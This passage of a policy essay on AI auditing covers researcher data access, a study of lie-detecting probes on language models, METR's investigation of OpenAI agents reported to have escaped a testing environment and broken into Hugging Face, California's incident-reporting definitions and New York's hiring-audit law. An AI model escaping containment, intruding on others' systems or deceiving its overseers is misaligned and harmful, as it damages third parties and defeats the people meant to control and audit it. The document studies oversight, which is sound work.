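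The European Union has gone further in creating a right to information. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to data from very large online platforms and search engines so that they can study risks to society. The European Commission's detailed rules for requesting non-public data took effect in October 2025. However, the EU's 2024 AI Act gave researchers and civil society no equivalent right. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) called on lawmakers to close this gap. A researcher could use Article 40 to study a large platform's recommendations, but not a hiring tool that an employer bought from a small vendor.

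### How much access an audit needs

Daniel Ho, who co-wrote *Outsider Oversight*, later returned to the question of access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much auditors gain from seeing inside a model, compared with asking it more questions or using more computing capacity themselves.

They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to answer an audit question about another model. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how many adjustable parameters it had. They ran each combination 64 times with different random starting conditions. If two combinations gave equally good audits, an auditor could in principle trade one resource for another.

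| Audit question | Models under audit | Access, from least to most | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the fairness gap? | 1,650 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 4 to 100 per estimate |
| Did the company report the model's real response? | 1,500 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 1 to 1,400 per model |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |

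A hidden layer is an intermediate stage of the model's calculation. In these tests, auditors with more access saw the layers nearest the output first, then worked back towards the input.

**Fairness gaps.** The fairness gap is the absolute difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimates and the true gaps. More access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap depends entirely on the model's outputs, and the auditor mostly needs enough of them to estimate two averages.

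In this task, a probe had to detect whether a company had manipulated its answer to a query. For example, an auditor might ask how a lending model treats one applicant, and the company might return the model's answer for a similar applicant whom the model treats differently. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

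With access only to predictions, the probe scored about 0.50 however many queries it had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction raised the probe's score by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but mainly when the probe had access to more than the prediction. These results strongly support white-box access where the auditor doesn't trust the company, although the simulated company passed on genuine internal data from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues did not test a company that also forged the internal data.

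The probe's task was to distinguish language models' lies from their honest replies, again scored by AUROC. It scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average. The gain from full access differed widely between models. It was 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, where the reply text alone was already quite informative.

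Those results come from the kind of lie the probes were trained on, in which the model had instructions to deceive. On new kinds of lie, even probes with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the familiar kind. When models lied by choosing a different answer under pressure, two of the probes did no better than chance. Extra transcripts often made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the training examples. An auditor with excellent access could therefore wrongly certify a model as honest because the detector was not trained on the kind of lie that model tells.

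Other evidence that Goyal and colleagues cite is also mixed. In one exercise, a team with access to a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. In another comparison, white-box lie detectors were only weakly better than black-box ones.

The 2022 claim about access therefore applies more to some types of audit than to others. A regulator investigating unequal outcomes might gain more from demanding 100 queries instead of four than from demanding access to hidden layers. A regulator that suspects a company of cheating should insist on access to the model's internals. But queries are also a form of access, which a company can restrict by capping them or closing the auditor's account. The fairness result therefore challenges *Outsider Oversight* less than it first appears to. The paper is also concerned with access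 to documents, records and sites, which this experiment did not vary.

The numbers should not go into a regulation. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers with five input features and synthetic data. The lie-detection task used much larger models, but with benchmark transcripts rather than records from real use. Goyal and colleagues also trained the probes on examples with known correct answers, which an auditor in a real dispute may not have.

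### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation at OpenAI into an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation, which show how a company can give generous access while keeping most of the control.

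Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to address gaps in the data that the three had noted in a draft. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and METR's checks suggested that these covered the great majority of the relevant activity. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

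The investigation covered seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had asked METR to add. It did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, the extent of the security breach or the company's plans to fix the problem. METR could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. It also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and also closed to its own researchers. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done but could not test how that model would behave in other circumstances.

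Computing capacity also mattered. METR used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI raised its usage limit from 40 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute to 400 million. The team could not have read all the transcripts in six days without AI help. But the model it used for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the models under investigation. METR found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had given misleading answers. It would be better for the auditor to use another developer's model, if the audited company could protect the transcripts.

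OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR partly addressed this by stating on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. This helps readers judge whether the redactions matter, but they still have to trust METR's statement.

METR took no payment beyond the credits, but it still had reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. It acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. A legal right to investigate would weaken this pressure because investigators would no longer need an invitation.

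### Embedded evaluators and the staff who talk to them

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with extensive access. Goyal and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2026 partnership with the consultancy Accenture as an example. They contrast a small group of such evaluators with a larger body of outside auditors who are more independent but have less access.

Evaluators who work inside a company for months could make it harder for the company to prepare for an inspection, since it would have to maintain any pretense the whole time. They can also investigate questions that depend on a system's internals or on records that outsiders don't know to request. But they depend on the company for access, and working alongside its staff may make them more lenient, as supplier auditors were at sites they had visited before, while outsiders can ask questions the company would never have put in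 a contract.

The fairness task needed little more than outputs, so regulators could leave many fairness audits to outsiders with secure accounts and high query limits. Embedded evaluators would be more useful for checking whether a company reports its models' behaviour honestly, but outsiders should still be able to repeat some of the evaluators' tests.

Both kinds of auditor also rely on employees who will speak to them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. On 8 October the three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, published an open letter denying misconduct (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026)). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with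 METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers leaked something they should have protected or were fired for cooperating with an evaluator.

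The safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed would not settle a case like this, because they protect researchers from lawsuits and account bans but do not protect employees from dismissal. Audit rules could specify what employees may tell an auditor and which material needs clearance first. Employees would then know when they could speak safely, and a company could more easily show that someone had broken the rules.

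## What triggers an audit and what is published afterwards

Raji and colleagues propose using the incident database from Raji's 2021 plan to decide which AI systems to audit. People report harm from algorithms to the database, and regulators look for patterns in the reports and set priorities. Auditors then test a precise question about the systems that attract repeated complaints, and a summary of their findings is published in a registry. Regulators could attract auditors to these systems by putting the work out to tender or offering bounties, and could base penalties on the results.

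### Who reports harm

The existing reporting systems that the paper offers as models take reports from different groups of people. Patients, carers and health workers tell the FDA about suspected side effects of drugs already on sale. FDA staff assess the reports, and the agency may then study the drug further or change its label. The Aviation Safety Reporting System relies on insiders such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who report near misses and their own mistakes. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes names from the reports. People who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Customers of banks and lenders complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes complaints to the company for a response.

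Outside reports work best when whoever makes them has good information, as when banks and employers report people's income to the tax authorities. Patients know which drug they took and pilots know what happened in the cockpit, but a rejected job applicant may not know that software scored the application, a problem Raji and colleagues acknowledge. Companies and agencies rarely disclose their use of algorithms, and people who suspect harm often lack the evidence or vocabulary to describe it. A complaints database for AI would therefore need a separate rule requiring organizations to tell people when they use an algorithm. Engineers at AI companies are more likely to know what happened, but they are unlikely to report much if they fear dismissal.

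The most encouraging evidence comes from nursing homes, where complaints predicted how homes performed at later inspections. Other research points to reporting bias, where some groups report the same problem less often than others. Residents of poorer and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to complain to their city about street conditions and nuisances. Recent complaints to the consumer bureau seem similarly biased, although early ones appeared to come more often from minority neighbourhoods.

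Raji and colleagues want regulators to adjust for these differences and actively seek reports from minority groups. The adjustment is difficult because it requires an independent measure of the harm each group suffers. Nursing homes have one because inspectors visit every year, whether or not anyone complains. A regulator that audited AI systems only after complaints would never find out about harms that no one reported. It could use part of its budget to audit systems picked at random, much as telecoms certifiers sample products already on sale.

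### The vaccine evidence

"Outsider Oversight" says that the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, predicts true safety concerns. This claim needs correcting. Its only source is a 2004 review by David Geier and his father Mark, who both argued that a mercury-based preservative in vaccines contributed to autism. That same year, a committee of the Institute of Medicine examined the Geiers' autism studies, several of which used this database, and found the methods so flawed that it could not interpret the results. Maryland's medical board suspended Mark Geier's licence in 2011 over the treatment of autistic children, and later revoked it.

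The health agencies that run the database caution that anyone can file a report and that a report does not establish that the vaccine caused the illness. They look for unusual patterns and then investigate them with better data. This worked in 1999, when reports of bowel obstruction after a rotavirus vaccine led to studies that confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

The paper's proposal still works without this source, because it needs reports only as a guide to where auditors should look. But a regulator should not rank the danger of AI systems by the number of complaints about them, because a popular chatbot could collect more complaints than a rarely used tool that does worse damage.

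The National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, recommended adverse event reporting for AI in November 2023. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote *Outsider Oversight*, was a member, so the paper may have influenced the recommendation. The idea could also have come from the committee's many other members or from medicine, which had used this kind of reporting for decades.

### California's duty to report incidents

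California's SB-53 relies on the developer to report incidents. This avoids the problem of uninformed victims, but it makes the legal definition of an incident very important. The law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
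- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

According to Goyal and colleagues, the definition is so narrow that the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped a testing environment did not trigger the duty. Nobody died or was injured, and the break-in was far below the scale of a catastrophe. The fourth category probably came closest, but breaking into another company's systems is not enough to meet it.

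The definition leaves out many near misses, which the aviation system collects. A break-in by escaped agents is useful evidence about how well a developer controls its models, even if the damage is limited. If the developer has no duty to report it, outsiders, like METR in this case, depend on the developer's willingness to talk.

A broader definition would produce more reports for the government to sort. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB-53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat this sorting as one of the early choices that will shape how the law works. They also conclude that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so a gap in California's definition could matter there too.

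### The price of a precise question

Once a regulator has picked a system, the auditor needs to know what to test. Vague instructions produce results that nobody can compare. Raji and colleagues cite climate reporting under guidance from the US securities regulator, where some companies disclosed nothing, others used boilerplate and a few gave detailed emissions figures. The Digital Services Act has a related problem, since no single auditor could examine an entire very large platform.

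"Outsider Oversight" suggests starting from existing law. An auditor could ask whether an advertising platform violates the Fair Housing Act's rules on disparate treatment, rather than whether it is biased. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. An auditor can test for this, for example by checking whether the platform lets landlords exclude users by race. A regulator can then use the answer to enforce the Act.

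However, the auditor may miss harm outside the question. Suppose the platform never uses race, but its algorithm learns from past clicks to show most housing adverts to white users. This could be disparate impact, a different kind of discrimination based on unequal effects. An auditor who answered only the paper's example question might clear the platform, and would learn nothing about privacy or fraudulent adverts.

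Companies can also use a narrow result to distract from other problems. Clearview AI advertised that its facial recognition was "100% accurate" across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. That result did not address the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had collected images of people's faces. Raji and colleagues hope that opening audits to many outside groups will bring in a wider range of precise questions. This would help, provided access extends to groups whose questions companies would rather avoid.

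### New York's hiring audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, shows what can happen when an audit question is precise but badly chosen. The law skips the complaint stage. Employers who use a covered hiring or promotion tool need an independent "bias audit" every year, and must post a summary on their websites. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

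impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. For tools that score candidates, the audit uses the share of each group that scores above the median. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

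For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits between July and December 2023. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective audit regime. After industry lobbying, the city narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. A tool is covered only if it replaces human judgement or is the main reason for a decision. The employer decides whether it meets that test, so two employers could reach opposite conclusions about the same software. The definition also excludes tools whose weights people set by hand, even if they chose those weights to discriminate.

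The interviewees also described great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors, and they disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Some auditors who had published reports declined to take part, and some of the researchers belonged to civil society groups that had commented on the city's draft rules. But the main gaps are visible in the law itself, so the criticism does not depend entirely on the interviews.

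For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published under the law up to early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 used software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not measure how many employers broke it. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) use the title phrase for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law.

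The published figures can also look better than they should. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 impact ratios in 13 reports were above the 0.8 threshold. But Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below it when the calculation accounted for applicants whose race or sex was missing from the data. In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants had not stated their sex and none advanced. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would fall to 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio to 0.67.

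Even a correct ratio is of limited use, because the required audits cover race and sex but not age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An employer could therefore publish a good ratio for a tool while recruiters discriminate at the next stage. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, concluded in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

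The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, and the city department responsible agreed to adopt most of the office's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but under the present law the city still could not make an employer stop using a discriminatory tool.

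### A registry instead of scattered web pages

New York's experience is good evidence for the registry that Raji and colleagues want. Employers did not have to send their audits to the city, and the city kept no public collection, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one. The researchers lost one report from their dataset because it disappeared from the web before they had saved it properly. A job applicant would have had little chance of comparing an employer's results over time. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository, preservation of old audits and a standard format.

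"Outsider Oversight" proposes a registry in which every audit would lead to a report, with at least a summary available either to everyone or to people who pass some vetting. Companies could no longer use non-disclosure agreements to hide bad results. Regulators would learn of problems directly, and standard-setters could see which failures keep recurring. The choice between public and vetted access is important, though, because a job applicant might not pass the vetting.

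Evidence on disclosure is mixed. A study of food businesses in Berlin found that they complied better with safety rules after inspectors had to publish their results. Secrecy protects bad auditors. PricewaterhouseCoopers kept its labour audits confidential, so other researchers and campaigners could not check them. Raji and colleagues add that publicly recognized auditors do more accurate work, but they cite a study of stock analysts.

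Restaurant grades suggest that disclosure can be too simple. Ho's study of ten jurisdictions found that grades were inflated and inconsistent. Grading also took inspectors' time away from more serious hazards, partly because they had to settle whether grades were accurate. Ho also co-wrote a study of a later trial in King County, Washington, which Raji and colleagues cite among those finding food safety disclosure ineffective. A registry that reduced each AI audit to a pass or a letter grade could create similar pressure to inflate results, since a company just below the cutoff would have a strong reason to argue with its auditor. A short account of what the auditor tested, found and could not examine would be harder to inflate, but harder for the public to use.

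### Keeping some findings private

Raji and colleagues favour "restricted transparency", under which some findings stay confidential. After the FDA decides on a medical device, it publishes a summary of the device's safety and effectiveness, with confidential material removed. The PCAOB, which inspects accounting firms, goes further and does not publish certain defects in a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes them within 12 months. This gives the firm a good reason to fix the defects quickly and less reason to hide them from inspectors.

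The PCAOB inspects auditors, so its bargain does not transfer easily to AI companies. It would suit an AI oversight board that found an audit firm's procedures sloppy, but a faulty hiring tool could keep rejecting qualified people while the fault was kept private for a year. A regulator could keep the incentive but set a much shorter deadline for products already in use, closer to the 90 days that security researchers commonly allow before publishing a flaw.

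Disclosure also costs money. One study estimated that complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's financial reporting requirements cost listed companies an average of $2.2 million each. OpenAI could easily afford that, but the same expense could ruin a small vendor of hiring software, which is another reason to keep the audit question narrow.

### The 2026 dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

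The companies worried that evaluators, especially those working inside their offices, might carry trade secrets to a rival. The parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The difficulty for evaluators is that a trade secret may also be evidence of risk. For example, details of how a company trained a model could help a competitor copy it and help the public judge whether it is safe. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

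Both companies disputed parts of this picture (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators until they understand Anthropic's models better. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over entire reports, and that it usually removes confidential details but lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts. The sources said that both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

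Anthropic's exception is serious because, although a new firm may make mistakes that the company can correct, it also has the most to lose by refusing a change. Under OpenAI's approach, readers at least know that something is missing, though they cannot judge whether it mattered. The registry could help if a regulator received the full report and checked the redactions. The company would still keep its secrets from competitors, but it would no longer make the final decision about what counts as a secret.

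That solution requires a government willing to publish, and the US government has kept even its own testing rules private. In August 2026, Axios reported that only participating companies would receive the details of a voluntary federal framework for evaluating advanced models (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for key documents about the framework under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration later declined to hand them over (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without the framework's details, outsiders could not tell what standard a model had met, even if its results were published.
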